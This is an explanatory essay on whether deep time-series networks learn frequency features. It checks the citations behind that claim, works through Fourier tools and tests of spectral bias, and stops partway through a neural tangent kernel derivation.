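# Whether deep networks learn frequency features from time series, and the argument from spectral bias

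## Time series, their frequencies and the claim about deep networks

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as a household's electricity use every hour, the voltage on a patient's scalp a hundred times a second, or a share price at the end of each week. The two main tasks are forecasting, which extends a series into the future, and classification, which attaches a label to a whole series. Deep neural networks are now widely used for both. A deep network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training runs the network on examples, measures its error with a loss function, and repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss (gradient descent). Researchers often write, as though it were common knowledge, that these networks learn the frequencies in their data, such as the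 daily swing in electricity use or a ten-per-second rhythm in the brain signal. Some of them build attacks and explanation methods on that belief, so it matters whether it is true, and in what sense.

*A Survey on Deep Learning based Time Series Analysis with Frequency Transformation* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard notation for forecasting and classification. At time $t$, a forecasting model receives the last $L$ values, $x_{t-L+1}, \dots, x_t$, called the lookback window, and returns estimates of the next $\tau$ values, called the horizon. With hourly data and $L = 96$, the lookback window covers four days. A classifier receives a complete series and returns a probability for each possible label. Many series have several channels, or measurements at each step, such as the three axes of a smartwatch's motion sensor.

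### From samples to frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a series of $N$ values as a sum of waves. It produces one coefficient for each whole number $k$ from 0 to $N-1$:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine that complete $k$ cycles over the $N$ samples. The formula multiplies the series by that wave, value by value, and adds up the products. If the series rises and falls in step with the wave, the products add up to a large total; otherwise they largely cancel. Each $X_k$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's amplitude (its size) and whose angle gives its phase (where in its cycle it starts), as IEEE's *Discrete Fourier Transform* explains. Signal frequency, the number of repeats per unit of time, follows from $k$ and the time between samples.

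Eight samples are few enough to do this by hand. Suppose a household draws 5 kilowatts at 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. and 1 kilowatt at midnight, on two consecutive days. The series is 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, 5, 1, and $k$ is the number of cycles per 48 hours.

For $k=0$ the wave is constantly 1, so $X_0$ is the plain sum, 32. For odd $k$ the wave takes opposite signs on the two days, and since the days are identical, their contributions cancel and $X_k = 0$. For $k=2$ the multipliers on each day are $1, -i, -1, i$, which gives $5 - 5i - 5 + i = -4i$ per day and $X_2 = -8i$. For $k=4$ they are $1, -1, 1, -1$, which gives 4 per day and $X_4 = 8$. The remaining coefficient, $X_6 = 8i$, is the complex conjugate of $X_2$.

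| $k$ | Cycles per day | Coefficient | Wave in the data | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | constant level of 4 | none |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | −8i and 8i | amplitude 2, peak at noon | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | amplitude 1 | 1/3 |

Dividing the coefficients by $N$ and combining mirror pairs gives the amplitudes in $x_n = 4 + 2\sin(\pi n/2) + (-1)^n$. As a check, this formula returns 1 at midnight. For any real-valued data, the coefficients above $N/2$ mirror those below it, so a chart that runs over every $k$ has slow frequencies at both ends and the fastest in the middle.

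The last column of the table is the power spectrum: the share of a signal's variance at each signal frequency. The household series has a variance of 3, of which the daily wave supplies 2 and the twelve-hour wave 1. This bookkeeping works because of Parseval's theorem, by which the sum of the squared values equals the sum of the squared magnitudes of the coefficients, divided by $N$:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} |x_n|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} |X_k|^2$$

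Both sides equal 152 here. The theorem implies that a forecast's total squared error is the same whether we sum it over time steps or over frequencies.

The convolution theorem concerns filters. To convolve a series with a filter is to slide a fixed set of weights $h_m$ along it and take a weighted sum at each position, $(x * h)_n = \sum_m h_m x_{n-m}$, with the index wrapping round at the ends. The theorem equates the DFT of the result with the product, frequency by frequency, of the two separate DFTs:

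$$\mathcal{F}(x * h) = \mathcal{F}(x)\,\mathcal{F}(h)$$

Averaging each household reading with the one before it gives the series 3, 5, 5, 3, 3, 5, 5, 3. The DFT of this filter is 1 at $k=0$, has magnitude 0.71 at $k=2$, and is 0 at $k=4$. The mean is therefore unchanged, the daily wave shrinks from amplitude 2 to 1.41, and the twelve-hour wave disappears. No new frequency appears, because a linear filter can only resize and shift the sine waves that go into it. Analog Devices' textbook chapter *The Discrete Fourier Transform* gives this property as the reason to decompose signals into sine waves rather than square or triangle waves.

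A Fourier coefficient covers the whole series at once, so it isn't tied to any particular time. If the household's first midnight reading is changed from 1 to 5, only one dip remains, and every coefficient from $k=1$ to $k=7$ has magnitude 4. Only the phases depend on the dip's position. A wavelet transform replaces the endless waves with short wiggles, each a stretched and shifted copy of one template: $\psi_{a,b}(t) = a^{-1/2}\,\psi((t-b)/a)$. The scale $a$ sets how slow the wiggle is and the shift $b$ sets its position in time, so each coefficient measures how much of one range of frequencies the series contains around one moment. Yi and colleagues list heavier computation as the drawback.

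### The models

Five families of model recur in this literature. Linear models compute each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the lookback window. DLinear, a baseline in *Dualformer* (2026), splits the series into a trend and a remainder and applies a separate linear layer to each. Recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is the best known, read the series one step at a time and update a hidden state, a vector that serves as memory. Convolutional networks slide short learned filters along the series, with nonlinear functions between the layers. In attention-based networks, chiefly Transformers, each position takes a weighted mix of information from the others, with weights that depend on the data. State-space models also carry a hidden state forward, but their core update is a learned linear equation.

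Transformers often receive a time series in patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. This is common in time series foundation models, which learn from many series and then forecast new ones with little or no further training. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) examine the effects of using patches in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*.

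### The claim and its citations

A bold version of the claim comes from computer security. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FreqBack, a method for planting backdoors in time series classifiers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a particular input pattern, called the trigger. The abstract cites as inspiration "the fact" that deep networks "inherently capture frequency domain features in time series data".

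The abstract gives no source for this claim. The body of the paper repeats it three times in different words, each time with a citation. The introduction says that time series networks "benefit from" frequency features and cites *FEDformer*, by Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2022). The related work section says that networks "are found to be able to capture" such features from training data and cites *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, by Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021). Two sections later, the paper says that networks "can capture" them and cites *FEDformer* again.

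A model can benefit from precomputed frequency features, or be capable of learning them but never do so in practice. The claim that deep networks "inherently" learn these features is stronger than either, because it implies that ordinary training on raw samples produces them without help.

Zeng and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the DFT that uses only cosines, to compare clean images with images that carried a backdoor trigger. The images were small photographs, traffic signs and faces. Clean images had most of their energy at low spatial frequencies, while images with the usual triggers had strong high-frequency components. A detector that received the transformed images caught 98.5% of the triggered ones on average. These results describe the frequency content of images and do not test what a network learns from a time series. Huang and colleagues' own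 Appendix D correctly describes Zeng and colleagues' paper as computer vision work on image triggers.

One comparison in the paper is weak evidence against the claim. When the detector for the small photographs received raw pixels instead of cosine coefficients, its detection rate fell from 90% or more to between 0% and 72%, depending on the trigger. A network that inherently extracted the frequency content of its input should have done better. The evidence is weak because the test triggers were absent from the training data and a detector can fail to generalise for many reasons.

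The FEDformer citation does concern time series, but FEDformer is a Transformer forecaster with Fourier and wavelet transforms built in. Zhou and colleagues added them because earlier Transformers "tend to fail", in some cases, to capture the overall character of a series, and they suspect this is because those models attend to and predict each time step separately. If adding a Fourier transform improves a forecaster, then frequency information is useful for forecasting. That doesn't show whether a network without the transform would have found the information, and Zhou and colleagues built FEDformer because they suspected that such a network often doesn't. FreqBack's five target classifiers (two recurrent, two convolutional, one with self-attention) have no such transform.

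FEDformer's designers share that suspicion with Yi and colleagues, who write that networks working on raw time steps are "usually incapable" of modelling global patterns such as seasonality, and give this as a reason to add frequency transforms. This line of work exists because its researchers disagree with an assumption made elsewhere in the literature, that networks find frequencies unaided.

The two papers that Huang and colleagues cite do not establish that an ordinary network learns frequency features from raw series. The claim could still be true, and Huang and colleagues also measured how much each classifier's loss rises when a wave of one frequency is added to its input.

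### The argument from spectral bias

Huang and colleagues never mention spectral bias. Other authors use it to reach a similar conclusion, and it gives the claim something closer to a theory. Spectral bias, also known as the frequency principle, is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. "Frequency" in this definition means function frequency: how rapidly the network's output changes as its input moves through the space of possible inputs. Step by step, the argument runs:

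1. Deep networks fit low frequencies first.
2. A time series is a sum of components at different frequencies.
3. So a deep network learns a time series by its frequencies, the low ones first.
4. So attacks on such networks, and explanations of their predictions, should work on frequencies.

Papers usually cite Rahaman and colleagues (2019) for the first step. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) credits them with showing that networks learn lower frequencies faster and more effectively. Work on differential equations relies on the same result. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) states that networks "tend to fit target functions from low to high frequencies" and illustrates this with a network that fits a one-dimensional function with three frequencies, lowest first.

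The second step follows from mathematics alone, since the inverse DFT rebuilds any finite series exactly from its coefficients, whether or not the series looks periodic.

Few authors set out the whole argument. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) come close in *Deep-Learning-based Frequency-Domain Watermarking for Energy System Time Series Data Asset Protection*, a paper on hiding an ownership mark in electricity data. They start from the decomposition of a series into frequencies and add that networks learning directly from time series favour components with "lower frequency and higher magnitude". Two small tests support this. In the first, a two-layer network fitted sine waves of 1, 5 and 10 hertz (cycles per second). After 1,000 passes through the data, its relative error, measured on the Fourier coefficient, was 0.05% for the 1 hertz wave, 44% for the 5 hertz wave and 84% for the 10 hertz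 wave.

The second test mixed the three waves at different amplitudes. When the 10-hertz wave was the largest and the 1-hertz wave the smallest, the order reversed, with an error of 28% at 10 hertz and 44% at 1 hertz. This is a bias toward high-power frequencies, a tendency to learn first, or best, the frequencies that carry most of the data's power. In many real series the slow components are also the powerful ones, which makes this bias hard to distinguish from a bias toward low frequencies. The remedy in the watermarking paper is to normalise the Fourier coefficients and train the network on those.

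Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *FreIE*, apply the first step to forecasting more directly. They start with a two-layer network that fits a sum of sines, move on to an LSTM, and then compare forecasters on real data, splitting the errors into low, middle and high bands. They conclude that "virtually all models" show spectral bias, using the term here for signal frequencies. Yu and colleagues give a similar history, in which "frequency bias" began as a finding about neural networks in general and later work extended it to Transformers and state-space models. They explicitly define frequency in terms of the Fourier modes of the input sequence.

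*Fre-CW* (2025), an attack on forecasting models, applies this idea in practice. The paper says that frequency features "play an important role in the prediction task" but that research on attacks has neglected them, so it optimises its perturbations with a loss in the frequency domain as well as one in the time domain. The same reasoning applies to explanations. If a classifier relies on frequencies, a chart that highlights the important time steps doesn't show which frequencies it used.

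## What would count as learning a frequency feature

An electrode on the back of the head picks up a rhythm of about ten cycles per second, which usually grows stronger when the patient closes their eyes. Suppose a network trained on such recordings predicts correctly whether the eyes are open. The statement that it has learned the ten-cycle rhythm could mean any of four things:

1. Sensitivity: the output changes when the ten-cycle band of the input changes.
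2. Filtering: the weights of some layer pass the ten-cycle band and weaken the others.
3. Readability: a simple formula, applied to the numbers that a hidden layer computes (its activations), returns the strength of the rhythm.
4. Use: the network's answer depends on that internal quantity, so that changing it changes the answer in the way one would predict.

The list runs roughly from weak to strong. The order is only rough because a layer can isolate a band that later layers ignore. It is easy to test for a weak sense and then claim a strong one. For example, Huang and colleagues measure sensitivity, but a few pages later they design their triggers on the basis that "models extract frequency domain features", which implies at least readability.

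### Sensitivity

The usual test is the Fourier heatmap, which Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied to image classifiers. For time series it works like this. Let $U_k$ be a wave that completes $k$ cycles over the series, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. Add it to every series in a dataset $D$ at a fixed size $\lambda$, and record the average rise in the model's loss $\ell$:

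$$S_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \Big[\ell\big(f(x+\lambda U_k),\,y\big) - \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Doing this for every $k$ gives one value per signal frequency. The formula is Huang and colleagues' version. Yin and colleagues plotted the error rate instead of the loss, and added or subtracted the wave at random. Neither definition specifies the wave's phase. Phase matters for a model that relies on particular time points, because a sine and a cosine of the same frequency peak at different times.

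A third version uses an infinitely small wave. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, take the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input and measure how much of it points along each wave, $|\nabla f(x)\cdot U_k|$. This version makes one limitation of all three easy to see. If the waves form a complete set of $N$ perpendicular sines and cosines, then by Parseval's theorem

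$$\sum_k \big(\nabla f(x)\cdot U_k\big)^2 = \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2.$$

Any model that reacts to small changes in its input is sensitive to some frequency, so only the shape of the heatmap can be informative. Even the shape is easy to misread.

A detector for the household's midnight dip could just output the first sample, $f(x)=x_0$. Nobody would call this a frequency feature. If we add a wave of size $\lambda$ and random phase to the input, the mean squared change in the output is $\lambda^2/N$ at every frequency. The change is the same at every frequency for the same reason that a series with a single dip has coefficients of equal magnitude at every $k$ above zero.

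Now let the detector average $m$ neighbouring samples instead of reading one. Its response to a wave of frequency $k$ becomes

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi k m/N)}{m\,\sin(\pi k/N)}\right|,$$

which falls from 1 at the slowest frequencies to 0 at $k=N/m$. With 100 samples and a ten-sample average, almost all the sensitivity lies below ten cycles. This detector still looks for an event at one fixed moment, yet its heatmap is what one would expect from a model that had "learned the low frequencies".

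A second test removes a band instead of adding to it. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, multiply an image's Fourier coefficients by a mask $M$ that is 0 inside the band and 1 elsewhere, transform back, and measure the loss of accuracy:

$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\cdot\mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

Removing a frequency band from the input comes closer to showing what a model relies on with ordinary data than adding a wave in that band does. If the data have no power in the band, removing it changes nothing, but an added wave may make the prediction much worse.

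*FLEXtime* (2024) points out that masking single Fourier components removes only the content that lines up with them. A rhythm of 10.5 cycles per window falls between two coefficients, so deleting both $k=10$ and $k=11$ still leaves about a fifth of its power. *timeXplain* (2020) offers two alternatives, either suppressing the band with a sharp-edged filter or replacing it with the same band from a randomly chosen series, so that the model still receives something in every band.

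For a forecaster there is also the relative error at each frequency. If $Y_k$ is a Fourier coefficient of what actually happened and $\hat{Y}_k$ the same coefficient of the forecast, the error is

$$e_k = \frac{|\hat{Y}_k - Y_k|}{|Y_k|}.$$

Zhou, Li and colleagues use this measure in their watermarking paper, in the tests with 1, 5 and 10 hertz waves. It becomes very large at frequencies where the data have little power, and it describes the forecast rather than the method that produced it. For example, a program that predicts the household series by copying yesterday's electricity use into tomorrow has zero error at every frequency the series contains, even though it never computes an amplitude or phase.

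### Filters, including random ones

We can test for filtering by taking the DFT of a layer's weights $h$. The magnitudes $|H_k|$ are the layer's frequency response. By the convolution theorem, the layer multiplies the amplitude of each wave in its input by the corresponding $|H_k|$. But every set of weights has a frequency response, so having one doesn't show that the layer has learned a frequency feature. Even nine random weights, slid along a series, will pass some frequencies better than others.

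Random filters can even produce something that looks like a finished frequency feature. Suppose a layer convolves its input with $h$ (wrapping round at the ends), squares the results and adds them up. The convolution theorem and Parseval's theorem together give

$$\sum_n (x*h)_n^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k |H_k|^2\,|X_k|^2.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the input's power at each frequency. It does not depend on the phases, and the result holds for any $h$. For inputs of fixed total power, the output is largest when all the power is at the filter's strongest frequency. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) proved this for images in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, for any filter whose strongest frequency is not zero. They also showed that without the wrapping, a plain sine wave is still nearly the best input, and that it gets closer to the best as the input grows.

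Saxe and colleagues then measured how well such untrained features classify images. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, a network with random filters and a trained linear classifier on top reached 95.2%, against 96.1% for a trained network of similar design. Training helped more on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where the best random-weight network scored 53.2% and the best trained one 59.5%. They recommend reporting random-weight performance so that readers can separate the contribution of the architecture from that of learning.

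*ROCKET* (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2019) provides an even better control for time series. It generates 10,000 random kernels (short convolutional filters) of 7, 9 or 11 weights each and never trains them. It keeps two numbers from each kernel's output, the maximum and the proportion of values above zero, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting 20,000 features. Across 85 standard datasets, ROCKET ranked slightly ahead of InceptionTime, an ensemble of five deep convolutional networks that was among the best classifiers at the time, though the difference was not statistically significant. ROCKET took under two hours for all 85 datasets on a single processor core, while InceptionTime took more than six days on graphics processors.

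Much of ROCKET's frequency coverage comes from dilation, which applies a kernel's weights to every $d$-th sample. If the original kernel has response $H(\omega)$ at angular frequency $\omega$, the dilated one has $H(d\omega)$, so a peak at $\omega_0$ moves down to $\omega_0/d$. The peak also repeats at intervals of $2\pi/d$, so a heavily dilated kernel passes many frequency bands. Dempster and colleagues draw $d$ at random for each kernel, and accuracy was clearly lower when they switched dilation off. The kernels don't need to be random, since a successor called MiniROCKET gets essentially the same accuracy from a fixed set, according to *HYDRA* (2022).

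If a trained convolutional classifier has band-selective filters in its first layer and classifies well, that doesn't show that training found the bands. ROCKET has both properties without training its kernels; it learns only how to weight the features they produce. A fair test would be to freeze the network's filters at their random starting values, train only the final layer, and compare the result with the fully trained network.

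The same caution applies to the frequency content of activations. *Temporal Convolutional Explorer Helps Understand 1D-CNN's Learning Behavior in Time Series Classification* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) takes the Fourier transform of each convolutional layer's output and computes its frequency centroid, the average frequency weighted by amplitude. But a layer that copies its input has the same centroid as the input, so the measurement depends on both the data and what the weights do to it. It should be compared with the centroids of the input and of an untrained layer's output.

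### A rhythm of unknown phase

The scalp recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so the ten-cycle rhythm can be at any point in its cycle at the first sample. To compute a frequency feature, a model must detect the rhythm wherever in its cycle it starts, and some models cannot.

A rhythm can be written as $x(t)=A\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$, with every phase $\varphi$ equally likely. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the samples. Shifting the phase by half a cycle turns $x$ into $-x$ and flips the sign of the readout, so the readout's average over phases is zero for every amplitude. If a detector fires when the readout exceeds a threshold, and the threshold is high enough that silence does not trigger it, the rhythm triggers it for at most half of the phases. The same symmetry limits a linear classifier to 75% accuracy in telling apart two equally common rhythms.

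Two filters and a nonlinearity solve the problem. Let the filters be a cosine and a sine at the frequency of interest, a quarter of a cycle apart ("in quadrature"), and let the window $T$ hold a whole number of cycles. Since

$$A\cos(\omega t+\varphi) = A\cos\varphi\,\cos\omega t - A\sin\varphi\,\sin\omega t,$$

and since over whole cycles $\cos^2\omega t$ and $\sin^2\omega t$ each integrate to $T/2$ while their cross term integrates to zero, the two filter outputs are

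$$c=\int_0^T x(t)\cos\omega t\,dt=\frac{AT}{2}\cos\varphi,\qquad s=\int_0^T x(t)\sin\omega t\,dt=-\frac{AT}{2}\sin\varphi.$$

Each depends on the phase. Squared and added, they don't:

$$c^2+s^2=\left(\frac{AT}{2}\right)^2$$

This is the squared magnitude of a Fourier coefficient. In the household series the daily wave has amplitude 2 and there are eight samples, so $AN/2=8$, which is the magnitude of $X_2$. Squaring matters because, although absolute values would also stop the positive and negative halves from cancelling, $|c|+|s|$ still varies by a factor of up to 1.41 as the phase changes. A network built from simple threshold units needs several filters per frequency to reduce this variation.

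*Classification of High-dimensional Time Series in Spectral Domain using Explainable Features* (2024) reports a simulation of this kind, with two classes that differ in their spectra but not in their average values. A linear discriminant classifier failed, while MiniROCKET, which applies a nonlinear count to its kernels' outputs, scored high.

### When the two descriptions are the same

Because the DFT is invertible, one can rewrite any model of the samples as a model of the Fourier coefficients. For example, one can write a linear forecast $Wx+b$ as $(WF^{-1})X+b$, where $X=Fx$, without changing its value.

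FITS is a forecaster that transforms the lookback window into frequencies, multiplies the coefficients by a learned matrix and transforms back. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) proves that without its optional low-pass filter, and with a lookback window of length $L\geq\tau-2$ for a horizon of $\tau$ steps, FITS can express exactly the functions $Wx+b$. The same holds for DLinear, which does not use a Fourier transform. In the paper's experiments, the trained models ended up nearly identical. Saying that FITS has learned frequencies while DLinear has learned time steps would therefore describe a difference in how the models are written rather than in what they learned.

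Training a nonlinear network doesn't necessarily favour sine waves over any other set of perpendicular patterns. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) studies fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every input. If such a network starts from Gaussian random weights and trains by plain stochastic gradient descent, its predictions have the same distribution after all the training and test data are rotated by any one orthogonal matrix. The DFT, written with suitably scaled sines and cosines, is an orthogonal matrix, and so is any fixed reordering of the time steps. The network therefore does equally well on raw samples, on Fourier coefficients, and on samples in a fixed scrambled order. Convolution breaks this symmetry, and so does the Adam optimiser, although a fully connected network trained with Adam still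 does equally well with any fixed ordering of the time steps.

Li and colleagues also give a task that is hard for such networks. The inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. The number of examples needed to learn this grows as $d^2$. If the $d$ numbers are Fourier coefficients in order of frequency, the task is to tell whether the lower half of the spectrum has more power than the upper half, which is a question purely about frequency. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a rotation, so the result also applies to a network trained on the raw samples.

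The claim that a network learned a frequency feature has content, then, only where the frequency description does some work. It may be shorter. The power at one frequency takes two squares in Fourier terms, but in terms of the samples it is

$$|X_k|^2=\sum_m\sum_n x_m x_n\cos\frac{2\pi k(m-n)}{N},$$

a sum of $N^2$ products. Or it may express an invariance: starting the recording later, with wrapping, changes the phase of $X_k$ and leaves its magnitude alone. For the midnight reading the advantage runs the other way, with one term in time against $N$ in frequency.

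### Reading a quantity out, and changing it

A linear probe tests for readability. One freezes the network, records its activations $h$ on many inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict some property $y$ of the input from $h$. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, apply such probes to a small version of Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's time series foundation model. Their inputs are pure sine waves of 2 to 250 cycles per 512 samples, at many phases, and the probe predicts, for example, whether the frequency is in the upper or lower half of that range. Varying the phase makes this a fair test, because a linear probe on the raw samples could not exceed the 75% accuracy ceiling.

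Pagani and colleagues score the probe by how many bits it would take to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The probe must predict each batch $B_j$ before training on it:

$$L=-\sum_j\sum_{(h,y)\in B_j}\log_2 p_{\theta_{j-1}}(y\mid h)$$

Here $\theta_{j-1}$ are the probe's weights after the previous batch. The score is $1-L/L_{\text{uniform}}$, where $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the code length under random guessing. It is near 1 if the activations let the probe encode the labels in very few bits, and near 0 if they don't help. The control is to train the probe on random labels, which it should fail to compress; if it succeeds, it is memorising. This is a risk with sine waves because they can have few distinct windows. A wave of 128 cycles in 512 samples, for example, repeats every four samples. The control doesn't show whether training made the frequency readable.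 Testing that requires running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

A readable quantity may also be a by-product that the network never consults. To test for use, one has to intervene. Pagani and colleagues use a method called LEACE, which replaces the activations $h$ by $Ph+b$, choosing $P$ and $b$ to solve

$$\min_{P,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-(Ph+b)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Cov}(Ph+b,\,y)=0.$$

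The eraser makes the smallest change that removes every linear trace of the property. They fit one eraser per decoder layer, with the earlier erasers active, so that later layers cannot restore the information. The model then generates 512 new values, and they compare the strongest frequency in its output with the frequency of the input.

If the forecasts keep the right frequency after the linear encoding of frequency is erased, the network did not need that encoding. If they get worse, this is some evidence that the network uses it, but not conclusive evidence, since damaging any part of a network tends to make its output worse. Erasing an equally large but unrelated part of the activations would show how much of the harm is general. A stronger test is to replace the internal pattern for ten cycles with the one for twenty and see whether the forecast oscillates at twenty.

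### Comparisons that can go wrong

An untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline for heatmaps too. Godfrey and colleagues checked their image networks before training and found mostly flat sensitivity across frequencies, but some of the deeper networks were already markedly more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Part of the slope in a deep network's heatmap may therefore come from the architecture rather than training.

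The size of the perturbation is harder to choose, because there is more than one fair way to set it. The Fourier heatmap gives every wave the same size. Real series usually have most of their power at slow frequencies, so the same wave may be small relative to the daily cycle and large relative to the hourly fluctuations. Abello and colleagues instead divide the spectrum into bands with equal shares of what they call energy, and also divide the accuracy lost by the distortion each removal causes. On larger photographs of animals, removing low frequencies reduced accuracy the most, but the middle and high frequencies mattered more per unit of distortion. Part of this reversal comes from defining energy as the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes, not of their squares. The bands therefore don't hold equal power, and removing a high-frequency band changes the image less. Both rankings are correct,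 and a paper that reported only one would be incomplete.

The choice of dataset also matters. *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark* (2025) applied one fixed shuffle of the time steps to every series in a dataset and retrained the classifiers. On some standard datasets accuracy did not fall, so the classifiers did not need the order of the samples or their frequencies. Such datasets are poorly suited to testing whether a network learns frequency features.

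Synthetic data allow a cleaner design, because tones of random phase give classes that differ only in frequency. A sawtooth that rises slowly and drops fast, and the same sawtooth reversed, give classes that differ only in shape if each series starts at a random point. Reversing a series leaves the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient unchanged, so the two classes have identical power spectra. A network that tells them apart must be using something other than the power in any frequency band.

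## Spectral bias: why networks fit slowly varying functions first

The argument from spectral bias rests on experiments with functions of a single number. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) gave a network one input $z$ between 0 and 1 and trained it to return the height of a curve at that point. The curve was a sum of ten sine waves:

$$y(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i),\qquad k_i=5,10,\dots,50$$

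Each $k_i$ is the number of times the output should rise and fall as the input moves from 0 to 1, so it is a function frequency. The network had six layers of 256 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias term, and applies the ReLU function $\max(0,u)$, which turns negative numbers into zero. Rahaman and colleagues trained the network for 80,000 steps on 200 equally spaced values of $z$. Every 100 steps, they took the DFT of the network's output and divided its amplitude at each $k_i$ by the target amplitude $A_i$.

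The low frequencies reached their targets first and the high ones last. In a second setting, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50, so the fastest wave had 100 times the power of the slowest. The low frequencies still reached their targets first. This result distinguishes spectral bias from a bias toward high-power frequencies. It also conflicts with the watermarking paper by Zhou, Li and colleagues, where the order reversed once the fastest wave had the largest amplitude.

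Rahaman and colleagues also tested how robust the fitted waves were to changes in the network's weights. They trained a network on frequencies 10 to 50 with equal amplitudes, then shifted its weights in random directions, using 100 directions for each size of shift. The high frequencies faded from the output at smaller shifts than the low ones. Apparently many weights must be precisely coordinated to produce a fast oscillation, and only a small region of the possible weight settings produces one.

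The paper also reports an experiment in which a network had to separate two classes of handwritten digit. The researchers added noise to the labels in the form of a wave $\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the vector of 784 pixel values. When $k$ was low, the network fitted the noise readily and did worse on clean labels. When $k$ was high, its error on clean labels first fell, as it learned the digits, and rose only later, as it fitted the noise. "Frequency" here describes how the label changes from one image to another, not fine detail inside an image.

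Finally, Rahaman and colleagues placed $z$ on a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower shape with up to 16 petals, and gave the network the point's two coordinates instead of $z$. The target had frequencies of 20 to 200 along the curve. The network fitted the high frequencies more easily when the curve had more petals. Petals move neighbouring values of $z$ further apart in the plane, so a function that oscillates quickly along the curve can vary more slowly across the plane. Spectral bias therefore depends on the target's frequency as measured in the inputs the network receives.

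### The theorem on ReLU networks

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. With a single input, its slope is a step function, whose Fourier transform falls off with frequency $k$ as $1/k$. Integrating the slope divides the transform by $k$ again, so the transform of the output falls off as $1/k^2$, which limits the output's high-frequency content.

Rahaman and colleagues' theorem extends this to $d$ inputs:

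$$\tilde f(\mathbf k)=\frac{c_0(\mathbf k)}{k}+\frac{c_1(\mathbf k)}{k^2}+\dots+\frac{c_d(\mathbf k)}{k^{d+1}}$$

Here $\mathbf k$ has one frequency for each input and $k$ is its length. Every numerator except the last is zero unless $\mathbf k$ is perpendicular to one of certain edges or faces of the flat pieces. The nonzero numerators neither grow nor vanish as $k$ increases. In almost every direction only the last term is nonzero, so the transform falls off as $k^{-(d+1)}$. In directions perpendicular to a crease it can fall off as slowly as $k^{-2}$. For example, the output of a single unit $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ changes only along $w$, so all its high-frequency content lies in that direction.

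The theorem holds for every ReLU network, trained or not, so it cannot by itself explain the order of learning. Rahaman and colleagues connect it to training through the numerators, which cannot exceed the number of flat pieces times the steepest slope. Steep slopes require large weights, and gradient descent enlarges weights only gradually. In their experiments, the weights grew as the network learned higher frequencies. When they fitted networks to a single sharp spike, which contains all frequencies equally, extra depth and a looser cap on the weights both helped them fit the high frequencies, while extra width helped much less.

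### The frequency principle

Xu, Zhang and Xiao made the same observation independently at about the same time and called it the frequency principle, as *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) recounts. The explanation that developed from this line of work starts from a single unit. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* gives it for smooth, S-shaped activation functions such as tanh. The contribution of frequency $k$ to the gradient for a unit with input weight $w$ contains the factor

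$$\exp\left(-\left|\frac{\pi k}{2w}\right|\right).$$

This factor is 535 times smaller at $k=5$ than at $k=1$ when $w=1$, but only 3.5 times smaller when $w=5$. The bias is therefore strong when the weights are small, as they usually are at the start of training. The same analysis suggests that giving high-frequency errors more weight in the loss would reduce the bias.

### How gradient descent shrinks an error

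The neural tangent kernel gives a more exact account. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) set out the derivation clearly in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*. Let $e_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ be the network's error on training example $i$, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. If the steps are very small, gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ according to

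$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_j e_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

Moving the parameters changes every output. By the chain rule, the error on example $i$ changes at the rate

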